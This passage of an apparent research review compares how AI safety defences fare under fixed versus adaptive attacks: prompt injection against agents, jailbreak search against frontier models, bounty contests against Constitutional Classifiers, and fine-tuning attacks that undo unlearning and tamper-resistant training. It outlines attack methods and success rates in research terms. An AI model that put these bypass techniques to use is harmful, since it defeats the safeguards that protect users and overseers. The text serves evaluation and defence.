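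He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found smaller gaps. They tested seven defences that Nasr and colleagues had also tested, using Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each defence, they took the highest attack success rate among five stock attacks and among six adaptive ones. On Qwen, the average across defences rose from 21.7% with stock attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and on Llama it rose by 11.5 points.

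The two averages come from different cases, however. He and colleagues ran the stock attacks on all 420 test cases but had the resources to run the adaptive attacks on only 40. To choose those, they tried six other, weaker stock attacks on the undefended model and kept cases where at least one worked. This selection alone could raise the adaptive figures. If a stock attack succeeds in 20% of all cases, and all of those are in the more vulnerable half, its ASR on that half is 40% without any change to the attack. The gap on Qwen is about that size. Selection could in principle explain even PIGuard's larger rise, from 5.7% to 50%. The 5.7% is 24 of the 420 cases, and if all 24 were among the 40, the stock attack's ASR on those 40 would be 60%. That much overlap is unlikely, but measuring how much of the gap comes from adaptation would require the stock attacks' results on the same 40 cases.

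The attackers were probably also weak, which would make the gap too small. The way He and colleagues chose the cases means that at least one of the six weaker stock attacks works on each case when the model has no defence. The best adaptive attack broke only 57.5% of the cases on undefended Qwen and 35% on undefended Llama, so trying all six stock attacks would have worked better. The attacker models that He and colleagues list have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, whereas Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write their injections.

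The comparison between defences is more reliable, because every defence faced the same 40 cases. On Qwen, the stock attacks had an average ASR of 3.3% against PIGuard and 17.1% against Prompt Sandwiching. Under the adaptive attacks, the ASR was 33.8% against PIGuard and 16.3% against Prompt Sandwiching. The same reversal occurred on Llama, so someone who chose between the two defences using the stock attacks would have picked the one that did worse against adaptive attacks.

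Nasr and colleagues' search gave the opposite order, with attack success rates on Gemini 2.5 Pro of 71% against PIGuard and 95% against Prompt Sandwiching. A likely reason is that PIGuard blocked much more in their tests than in He and colleagues'. It cut the share of ordinary tasks completed almost by half in Nasr and colleagues' tests but did not reduce it in He and colleagues', where Qwen completed 63.9% with the filter and 61.9% without it. Two live tests can therefore disagree about which defence is better, even when both use AgentDojo.

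He and colleagues also trained their own defence, which makes the model check before each tool call whether the call follows from the user's request. No adaptive attack succeeded against it in more than 3 of 40 cases (an ASR of 7.5%), which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. The attackers were the same weak ones, and the history of image classifiers is a good reason to wait for an outsider's attack before relying on one by the defence's designers.

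Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still got through when they combined several filters. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, attacked detectors that he had built himself. One had caught 19 of 20 injections, but it caught none of 20 new ones written with knowledge of how it worked. A second detector's catch rate also fell to zero, but his full set of detectors caught all 20 of the injections that had beaten it. Those injections targeted only the second detector, so they were another fixed test for the full set.

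### Jailbreaks against current models

A filter can also do well on direct harmful requests and make almost no difference to an adaptive jailbreak. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) put the filter Llama Guard 3 in front of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The ASR fell from 25.9% to 2.8% for plain HarmBench requests, but only from 98.0% to 97.9% for one adaptive attack and from 50% to 39.9% for a second. Le and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, so they had no reason to make the filter look good. Their results also suggest the choice of model can matter more than the filter. With no defence, the first adaptive attack had an ASR of 30% against GLM 5.2 and 19% against Kimi K3.

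In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on three Anthropic models: Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1. This is the current version of the red-team study mentioned earlier, which covered only the first two models. Every attack used the same 7,826 harmful requests and the same judges. The fixed attacks were six standard ways to disguise a request, such as encodings and role-play templates. In the persuasion attack, an attacker model reworded each request once without seeing any response. In iterative rewriting, it revised the request after each refusal. In tree search, it wrote several versions, dropped the weak ones and developed the rest over at most three rounds.

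| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Persuasion, one attempt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative rewriting (only some of the requests) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first and last rows use different denominators. Franco counted each of the six disguises as a separate attempt, but a whole tree search as one. The disguises succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8, so they broke at most 80 requests, or 1.0% of the total, while tree search broke 667. Tree search was therefore at least 8 times as effective per request, rather than the 50 times calculated from the percentages. For Fable 5 the ratio is at least 23. The low result for disguises also shows that well-known tricks now rarely work on these models.

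Franco attributes most of the remaining weakness to adaptive attacks. This fits Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 better than Fable 5.1, against which a single persuasive rewording worked almost as often as tree search. The persuasion attack never uses the target's responses, so feedback can't explain its success. But it does use fresh wording for every request, unlike a list of standard disguises. At least for Fable 5.1, a fixed test set with new and varied wording might have found most of the weakness.

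The judging had a large effect on these figures. During each attack, a scoring model flagged apparent successes, which a panel of five models from different companies then re-judged. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of the five confirmed it. The panel rejected 53% of the 6,840 apparent successes, leaving 3,217. For iterative rewriting against Opus 4.8, it rejected 84.5%; without the panel, the ASR would have been about 49% rather than 7.7%. The judges' strictness varied widely, with Gemini 3.8 Flash classifying 20% of the flagged responses as harmful and GPT-6 Astra Pro 66.5%. Requiring four votes makes Fable 5.1 look less robust than Opus 4.8 on persuasion and tree search combined (8.2% ASR against 5.8%), but requiring only two makes Opus 4.8 look very slightly worse.

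Fable 5's low attack success rate (ASR) under tree search is largely due to attempts that got no response. It responded to only 56% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among tree-search attempts that got a response, the ASR was 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 has another problem, because Franco changed the attacker between rounds. He used Qwen3 32B to attack the first two models and Qwen3.8 27B to attack Fable 5.1, with both attackers in versions without safety training. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised all the rates by a similar factor, but the persuasion rate rose eighteenfold and the tree-search rate less than twofold. The tree-search rate for child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

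The fall is good evidence that the model itself changed, but the argument about similar factors is weaker. A better writer should help most when the attacker has only one attempt, since a search can make up for poor wording by trying again. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would separate the two effects, but Franco hasn't done this. He considers the direction of the change reliable but its size uncertain.

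### The attacker's budget

A critic could object that we learn little about real risk from an attacker with an unlimited budget, because almost any defence fails eventually and most people who attack a chatbot or an email assistant will give up long before a research team would. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defence holds at all. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take too much computation, as in cryptography, but only if that computation is beyond current technology.

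That reply defends their method, but their results are a better answer. The search could use up to 800 queries per case, but the median successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro took 13 to 46, depending on the defence. The highest median for any combination of model and defence was 110. These medians exclude cases where the search failed. For comparison, a standard GCG run makes 256,000 queries to optimise one short string. Franco's tree search had at most three rounds, and about half of its successes against the two Fable models came in the first. A patient amateur with the right software could therefore have carried out most of these attacks.

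The objection is stronger when it concerns what the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues' program read the agent's output and tool calls after every attempt, and it also received the confidence score of any filter. Someone who emails a malicious message to a stranger's assistant may never learn what the assistant did with it. They could practise on their own copy of the same product, but they would not know the victim's exact request or settings. Franco's attacker saw only the model's text, as an ordinary user would, so those lower rates are easier to apply to a public chatbot. Later experiments vary access and budget separately.

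Even testing with a realistic attack would not predict the number of incidents, which also depends on how many people attack and how. Nasr and colleagues concede that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. If nearly all attackers paste in known text, the ASR on a fixed set of such text will be closer than 90% to what an operator experiences. But this can change quickly, because one person can run the search and publish the result for others to copy. The risk then depends on how well the published attack works on new targets and how fast the developer can respond.

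### Permissions enforced outside the model

A large attack budget matters much less when the defence does not depend on the model detecting an attack. The best-known example is CaMeL, a 2025 system from a team that included two of AgentDojo's designers. The agent writes its plan as a short program before reading any untrusted data. If a user asks how many appointments she has today, the plan is to open the calendar and count the entries. A malicious calendar entry might corrupt the count, but it cannot add a step that sends an email.

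According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL also checks each tool call against rules about where the data came from. An ordinary sandbox that permits email would let an injection send private data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can refuse that message because of the data in it. The paper also criticises CaMeL for writing its plans in a subset of Python, because features of the language make it hard to prove strong guarantees about where information flows.

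Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL against adaptive attacks, because its design would have stopped any injection in most of their scenarios. They add that systems like CaMeL suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. For example, an agent asked to carry out whatever an email requests can't write its full plan before reading the email.

In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) combined a guarantee of this kind with an ordinary defence and tested both. Each input gets a trust level from the channel it arrives on. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, documents and web pages, in that order. Anything that combines several inputs takes the lowest level among them. An ordinary program outside the model allows an action only if the inputs that control the action rank high enough. Shkolnikov checked all 8,729 configurations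 of a finite version of the system, found none in which a low-trust input could cause an action, and proved that the result holds for inputs of any depth.

Adaptive attackers then tried 12 times to trigger an unauthorised action and failed each time. Twelve failures alone would be compatible with a success rate of up to 22%, so the proof is much stronger evidence than the test. The proof assumes that the operator labels the channels correctly and that nobody has tampered with the program.

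The guarantee covers actions but not what the model writes. Shkolnikov protects the text by having the model reduce each untrusted input to plain statements of fact before using it. This stopped 94% of injections in a fixed test and 87% under adaptive attack (26 of 30 scenarios), a difference that could be chance. In one failure, the model wrote a haiku about two characters when the operator had asked for a summary of their relationship. The haiku was harmless, but the permission system would not stop a false statement about a medicine or an invoice either, which could be harmful.

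Answer quality with the defences was 0.96 of the level without them, but this was measured on 30 text tasks, and the difference was a single task. The test did not cover agents whose job is to act on what they read. Le and colleagues' results for DRIFT, a system that also keeps untrusted content from directing the agent, are more informative about such agents. On AgentDojo, DRIFT lowered the ASR of fixed attacks from 49.0% to 3.7%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 89.7% to 86.6%. On AgentDyn, an extension with shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks, the ASR fell from 33.0% to 2.1%, but task completion fell much further than on AgentDojo, from 73.3% to 28.3%.

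He and colleagues left such systems out of their comparison because they think current benchmarks can't judge them fairly. In some tasks the injection can't succeed because the plan is made in advance, and in others the agent loses information it needs. A fair test would use tasks that the agent can complete only by relying on untrusted data, and would check whether it used the data without obeying the instructions hidden in it.

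## Human attackers against defences that passed benchmarks

In August 2024, automated attacks on language models were weaker than they are now, and a person chatting with a model could often do better. Li, Han and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on four defences for Llama 3 8B in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. One of the four, RR, is the training method behind Circuit Breakers, which Nasr and colleagues later broke with an automated attack. LAT trains the model while perturbing its internal activations, DERTA trains it to break off a harmful answer midway, and CYGNET is a closed model from Gray Swan.

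Each request went first to one professional attacker, who had 30 minutes to talk to the model. If the first attacker got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch, and a third took over if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. At least six people worked on each defence. A jailbreak counted only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o judged the answer harmful, and GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that reviewers had approved.

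| Defence | Best single automated attack | Any of the automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

The conflict is clearest for LAT. CYGNET's zeros come from its developer's own tests, possibly with a different system prompt, so Li and colleagues advise against comparing them directly with the 70.4%. DERTA had hardly passed the automated tests, since the six attacks together succeeded on 68% of the requests. The automated results were also a poor guide to how the defences would rank against people. CYGNET looked stronger than RR in those results, but human attackers broke it more often.

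These figures don't establish that people attack better than programs, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because the two worked under different threat models. The people could talk to the model over many turns, choose among three levels of randomness and, in some cases, hand a request over to a colleague. The programs had a single turn and ran on HarmBench's default settings, although two of the six could use the model's weights. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn, so much of the gap may come from the longer conversation. Li and colleagues suggest testing this by limiting the same people to one turn, but they did not do so. Either way, the single-turn results were misleading about any product that lets users reply. The average successful jailbreak took only 13 to 17 minutes.

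People also did better than the six programs combined against RMU, an unlearning method. Their success rate on 43 biosecurity questions was 25.6 percentage points higher. The 30-minute limit did not apply to this test, and people spent 240 hours on it in total.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested one family of filters with fixed tests and human attackers in turn, so we can see how well each result predicted the next. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. A language model writes many examples of each category, including translations, paraphrases and imitations of known jailbreaks. These examples are used to train two filters, one of which checks the user's input. The other checks the answer as the model writes it, estimates after each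 token whether the whole answer will be harmful, and can stop it partway.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype with a bounty programme. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, of whom about 183 became active. Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward was $15,000, and the programme paid out $95,000 in total. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), based on usage logs calibrated with their own reports. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is a cautious figure from the low end of that interval.

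Nobody found a universal jailbreak. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. By that standard, none of the 113 reports contained all ten answers, though nine contained more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report contained more than five.

Willison objected at the time that even a jailbreak working on only some of the questions would reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose the harder target because they worried about novices who need help at every stage of a long process. A novice with an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten stages would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. This argument is weaker if only one or two stages are hard and a textbook covers the rest.

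Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a bug that let up to 128 tokens through after a filter had flagged the text. They excluded it from the results, which makes sense in a test of the filters, but someone attacking a real product would still use such a bug. Many of the partial successes were weaker than they look, because participants did best by softening the question or eliciting very long answers that scored well with the judge.

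The prototype was also unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The revised version used smaller filters that blocked only information about chemical weapons, and Sharma and colleagues judged it on fixed tests. The main one included 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques absent from the filters' training data. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper, the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. No single technique worked on all ten of the test's questions, and Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the filters protected against universal jailbreaks.

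A public demonstration soon contradicted that. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to make the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. (Anthropic's chart has the same 339 people passing the first question, so the count probably excludes those who failed it.) Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them, a team of two, used a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered another's method borderline universal. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

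The fixed test may well have been right about the attacks it contained. But it was poor evidence about universal jailbreaks, because it could only combine techniques the researchers already knew. The demonstration also had a bias, in favour of the attackers. Participants learned from an automated judge whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate suspicious users and patch weaknesses.

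The two results are compatible with equal robustness, even though a similar amount of effort broke the revised filters but not the prototype. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a 4,720-hour contest would find none about 28% of the time (e^(−4720/3700)). Differences in the questions and feedback may also have affected the results.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found further weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces or get the model to disguise its answer, and a filter that checks only one side of the conversation may miss both. The new "exchange" filter checks the answer together with the input. Later versions save computing power by adding a simpler first stage that passes only suspicious conversations to the full filter. In the final version, the first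 stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal calculations.

Cunningham and colleagues had bounty hunters try to get each version to answer eight target questions. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks in the programme | Real traffic refused |
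|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older two-filter design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach the company had tested. The counts are too small to establish that ranking. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Attackers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. At the demonstration's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, they would find none 63% of the time.

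There is better evidence that the filters became more practical. The final version adds only about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in refusals is less solid, because its baseline is the imprecise 0.38% figure. Measured against the table's 0.073% for the older design, the drop is about a third.

Stronger attackers then overturned some of the clean results. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports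 that, with 25 harmful biology requests, this attack evaded the latest deployed filter 92% to 100% of the time on three Claude models. It reduced the models' capabilities by less than 5%, so they remained useful to an attacker. The search for a jailbreak sets off many warnings before it succeeds, so Davies and colleagues recommend monitoring across interactions as well as within each one.

### The Gray Swan agent competition

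Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger contest, this time against agents, between 8 March and 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports almost 2,000 participants and a prize fund of $171,800. Participants attacked anonymised models in simulated jobs, such as a medical clerk instructed never to reveal another patient's records. They could attack as the user or plant text in data the agent would read. An automated judge marked the results, and government experts heard appeals.

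More than 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Every model broke its rules on every target behaviour at least once. Planted text worked much better than direct requests, with success rates of 27.1% and 5.7% per user session. Those two rates aren't comparable with the 3.4%, which is per attempt.

Attacks often worked on models other than the one they were written for. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* puts the share at 15% to 50%. In a follow-up contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 participants attacked 13 models with planted text. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message to the user. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest,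 at 8.5%. How well attacks transferred between models depended heavily on the direction. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but almost none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5.

### From contest to benchmark

ART, on which Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 63% after a hundred attempts, is built from attacks made in the 2025 contest. The organisers used a stricter judge to remove doubtful successes, then kept up to five attacks for each pairing of a model and a behaviour. The final 4,700 attacks cover nearly every pairing, since 22 models and 44 behaviours allow at most 4,840. In 2025 the organisers ran these attacks on 19 models, two of which had not taken part in the contest, and most of the 19 failed on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts.

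Later models did far better. The personal site cozypet, quoting Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, reports that the attack success rate after a hundred attempts was 15.9% for Sonnet 4.6, 6.0% for Opus 4.7 and 9.6% for Opus 4.8. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, Anthropic then replaced ART because its models had nearly saturated the benchmark.

It is hard to tell how much of this fall is real improvement. Gray Swan planned to keep ART as a private leaderboard to prevent overfitting to known attacks. But developers sponsor these contests, and after the follow-up Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models. Training on such data may teach a model to resist familiar phrasing without making it much harder for a person to find new attacks. hugobowne notes in *Gray Swan* that Gray Swan and Anthropic also corrected grading errors before publishing the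 results for Claude Mythos Preview, so the 63% for Opus 4.5 may not be comparable with later figures.

Turning contest attacks into a benchmark removes the attackers' ability to adapt. A contestant whose trick from last year fails will try another, but the benchmark keeps the old trick, which lowers the ASR of every model that now resists it. A low ASR can therefore mean that the attacks are outdated. An increase is easier to interpret. If old attacks succeed more often against Opus 4.8 than they did against Opus 4.7, something has probably gone wrong, because a real attacker could use them too.

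A benchmark's results also depend on which attacks it includes. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,679 attacks from the follow-up contest, and 2.5% of them, or about 67, worked against Opus 4.5. Only 44 of the attacks, 1.6% of the total, had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5. At least half of those worked again when the researchers reran them, so they account for at least roughly a third of the 67. Most of the other attacks had beaten weaker models, and a benchmark with a larger share of strong attacks would have shown a much higher success rate against Opus 4.5.

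ART's replacement has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and for now it again distinguishes between the leading models. Schneier on Security quotes attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark (the most robust model from another company) and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Dziemian and colleagues expect any fixed set to become obsolete and planned to repeat their contest with new scenarios and models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), six rounds had taken place by August 2026, followed by a three-week public bounty on agents in production.

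### What a contest can establish

A contest's success rate depends on what the organisers count as an attempt. In the follow-up contest, participants made 271,588 attempts, sent 67,634 of them to the judge and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The share of scenarios that anyone broke is more useful to an operator who faces determined attackers. It was 13 of 37 for Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

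For most of the models, those shares combine the efforts of between 130 and 160 attackers, and they depend heavily on who takes part. A single participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, several models would probably have looked safer. Contests try to attract such people, but the best attackers may not take part. The experts who broke the two-stage filter, for example, did so outside Anthropic's bounty programme.

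Prizes influence what participants do, as they did in Nasr and colleagues' contest. The 2025 Gray Swan contest rewarded the number of successes as well as speed, which gave people a reason to reuse a working attack on as many targets as possible. Sharma and colleagues' programme rewarded an answer once it had half the detail of an unprotected model's, so participants had little reason to look for a stronger jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues concede that better incentives might have produced one. Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

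Participants also know more than most real attackers. In the follow-up contest, they could read the whole conversation up to the planted text, knew which action they had to cause, and saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack. The participants' extra information supports that claim, but the results would be a true upper bound only if participants had found the best attacks, which a three-week contest can't guarantee.

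Researchers can't repeat a contest under the same conditions. Some attacks fail when rerun on the same model, and participants learn as they go. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest late, when people already knew what tended to work, and the organisers think this may have inflated its attack success rate. Researchers can, however, rerun a fixed benchmark on every new model at little cost, which is a good reason to keep one even after it is no longer hard.

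A contest that nobody wins is the hardest result to use. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which some 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from an assistant running on Opus 4.6 all failed. At the 0.5% attack success rate against Opus 4.5 in the follow-up contest, about 30 would have succeeded. The difference could come from the newer model, the written rules against prompt injection in its instructions, or less skilled or less well-informed attackers. Willison agrees that training has made these attacks much harder but still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

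## Unlearning and tamper resistance tested by retraining the model

The attackers described so far could change only what a model reads. Someone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model (train it further), which may bring back knowledge the developer tried to make it unlearn. Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep a safeguard working even after an attacker fine-tunes the model.

The usual fixed test for both unlearning and tamper resistance is WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing gives about 25%. If a model's score falls to that level while its score on a general exam such as MMLU changes little, designers usually take this as a sign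 that the knowledge is gone.

### Removed or only suppressed

A score of 25% shows only that the model no longer picks the right letter more often than chance. The knowledge may be gone, or the training may have added something that disrupts the answer. RMU, the unlearning method researchers most often use for comparison, makes the second explanation plausible. It trains the model to produce noise in its internal calculations when it reads hazardous text and to process other text as before. A model could do this by recognising dangerous topics and scrambling its calculations, with the knowledge still in the weights.

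Fine-tuning on text that doesn't contain the missing knowledge can separate the two explanations, because any knowledge that returns must have still been in the model. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tried this on Zephyr 7B, which scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio before any intervention. They compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with using DPO to train the model to refuse hazardous questions. They then fine-tuned each version on ten examples of permitted material, such as general biology.

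| Method | Score after the intervention | Score after ten permitted examples | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO (unlearning) | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

RMU was easier to undo than refusal training, which isn't meant to remove knowledge. NPO was the hardest to undo, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by six points. All three versions recovered fully after retraining on 1,000 examples. Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model's score to 64.7% without changing any weights, by subtracting one direction from the model's internal activity at each layer. Subtracting a direction can't add knowledge, so RMU had left it in place.

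### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Retraining on ten examples can hardly teach a model the answers to 1,273 questions, but longer retraining might, so a higher score could then reflect new learning. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this problem by using facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of historical events.

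Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn the dates of 785 unrelated events. The tester divides them at random into five groups of 157, trains the model on four groups with the correct answers, and tests it on the fifth. Learning that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 doesn't help the model date an unrelated treaty, so if the unlearning removed the facts, the score on the fifth group should stay near chance. If the model has only learned to suppress dates, training on 628 of them may undo the suppression for the other 157 too.

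The method depends on the facts being independent, and Deeb and Roger checked this with invented birthdays. They took a model that had not been trained on any of the birthdays and trained it on all but a test group. Its accuracy on the test group reached at most 31.2%, not far above guessing.

They tested RMU and two other unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's score on the fifth group after retraining, divided by the original model's score after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining (the main stage of training, on a huge body of text), the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that largely preserved other abilities. This ratio somewhat overstates recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a model with no knowledge left would score 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery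 rate of 88% would still mean a score of 53%, about 80% of the way from guessing to the original model's score.

The result was different for birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35% on these birthdays. Benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them may therefore make unlearning look better than it is, though this evidence comes from a single dataset.

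A low recovery rate wouldn't prove removal either, since a model might hide each fact separately. Deeb and Roger built a model to hide some birthdays but still give others. Retraining raised its score on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, so the test can uncover at least some selective hiding.

### Safeguards built to survive fine-tuning

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which first applies unlearning and then trains the model to withstand simulated fine-tuning attacks. The paper tested TAR against 28 attacks and reported resistance for up to 5,000 training steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) repeated three of those attacks on the published model with the original code. In the original tests, two of the three had failed completely and the third had raised the WMDP-Bio score to about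 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds, the best run of each raised the score above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

The designers' figures fell within the range of these reruns, so they had reported their results correctly. But an attacker can make five runs and keep the most harmful result, which is hard to predict from a single run. The same problem arose with RepNoise, a defence that pushes the model's internal representations of harmful questions towards noise. Its designers had always presented the attack data in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data, the most harmful of five runs produced a model about as harmful as the undefended one at two of the three learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights).

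TAR's resistance depended on the attacker's settings. In the attacks that failed, the model's error rose sharply during the first few steps, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up, a period of smaller initial steps, from 30 steps to 100 and then reduced the step size gradually. This largely removed the spike, and the attack worked consistently. TAR had blocked one way of running the attack, much as the image defences of 2018 had disrupted the standard attack's gradient. Training on permitted data alone also recovered most of the score.

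The TAR paper reported the average result across its 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of these were the same attack on the same data with different settings. The average also hides that one of the paper's own attacks largely broke the safeguard.

Even the static test was unreliable. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard format, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and graded the full answers. The next version fixed this but often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" In both versions, the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 74.4% to below 5%, damage that WMDP-Bio would not detect.

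Later unlearning methods have not clearly done better. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) re-tested several well-known ones and found that none prevented relearning once the attacker had tried enough learning rates.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can also filter the training data so that the model never learns the hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents, dropping every one that contained at least two terms from a list related to hazardous biology. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

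They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted throughout, whereas researchers had usually undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid Circuit Breakers but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. We would expect this if Circuit Breakers only suppressed knowledge that the filtered models had never learned.

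O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test that never shows the options together. Their finding weakens some of the earlier evidence, because a recovered score of 45% could come from test-taking tricks. Scores above 60% are much harder to explain that way.

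The filtered models could still answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but every combination of defenses failed when fine-tuning was used together with such passages. Filtering seems to work for precise facts, but much less well for general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere.

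### Disputes and new methods in 2026

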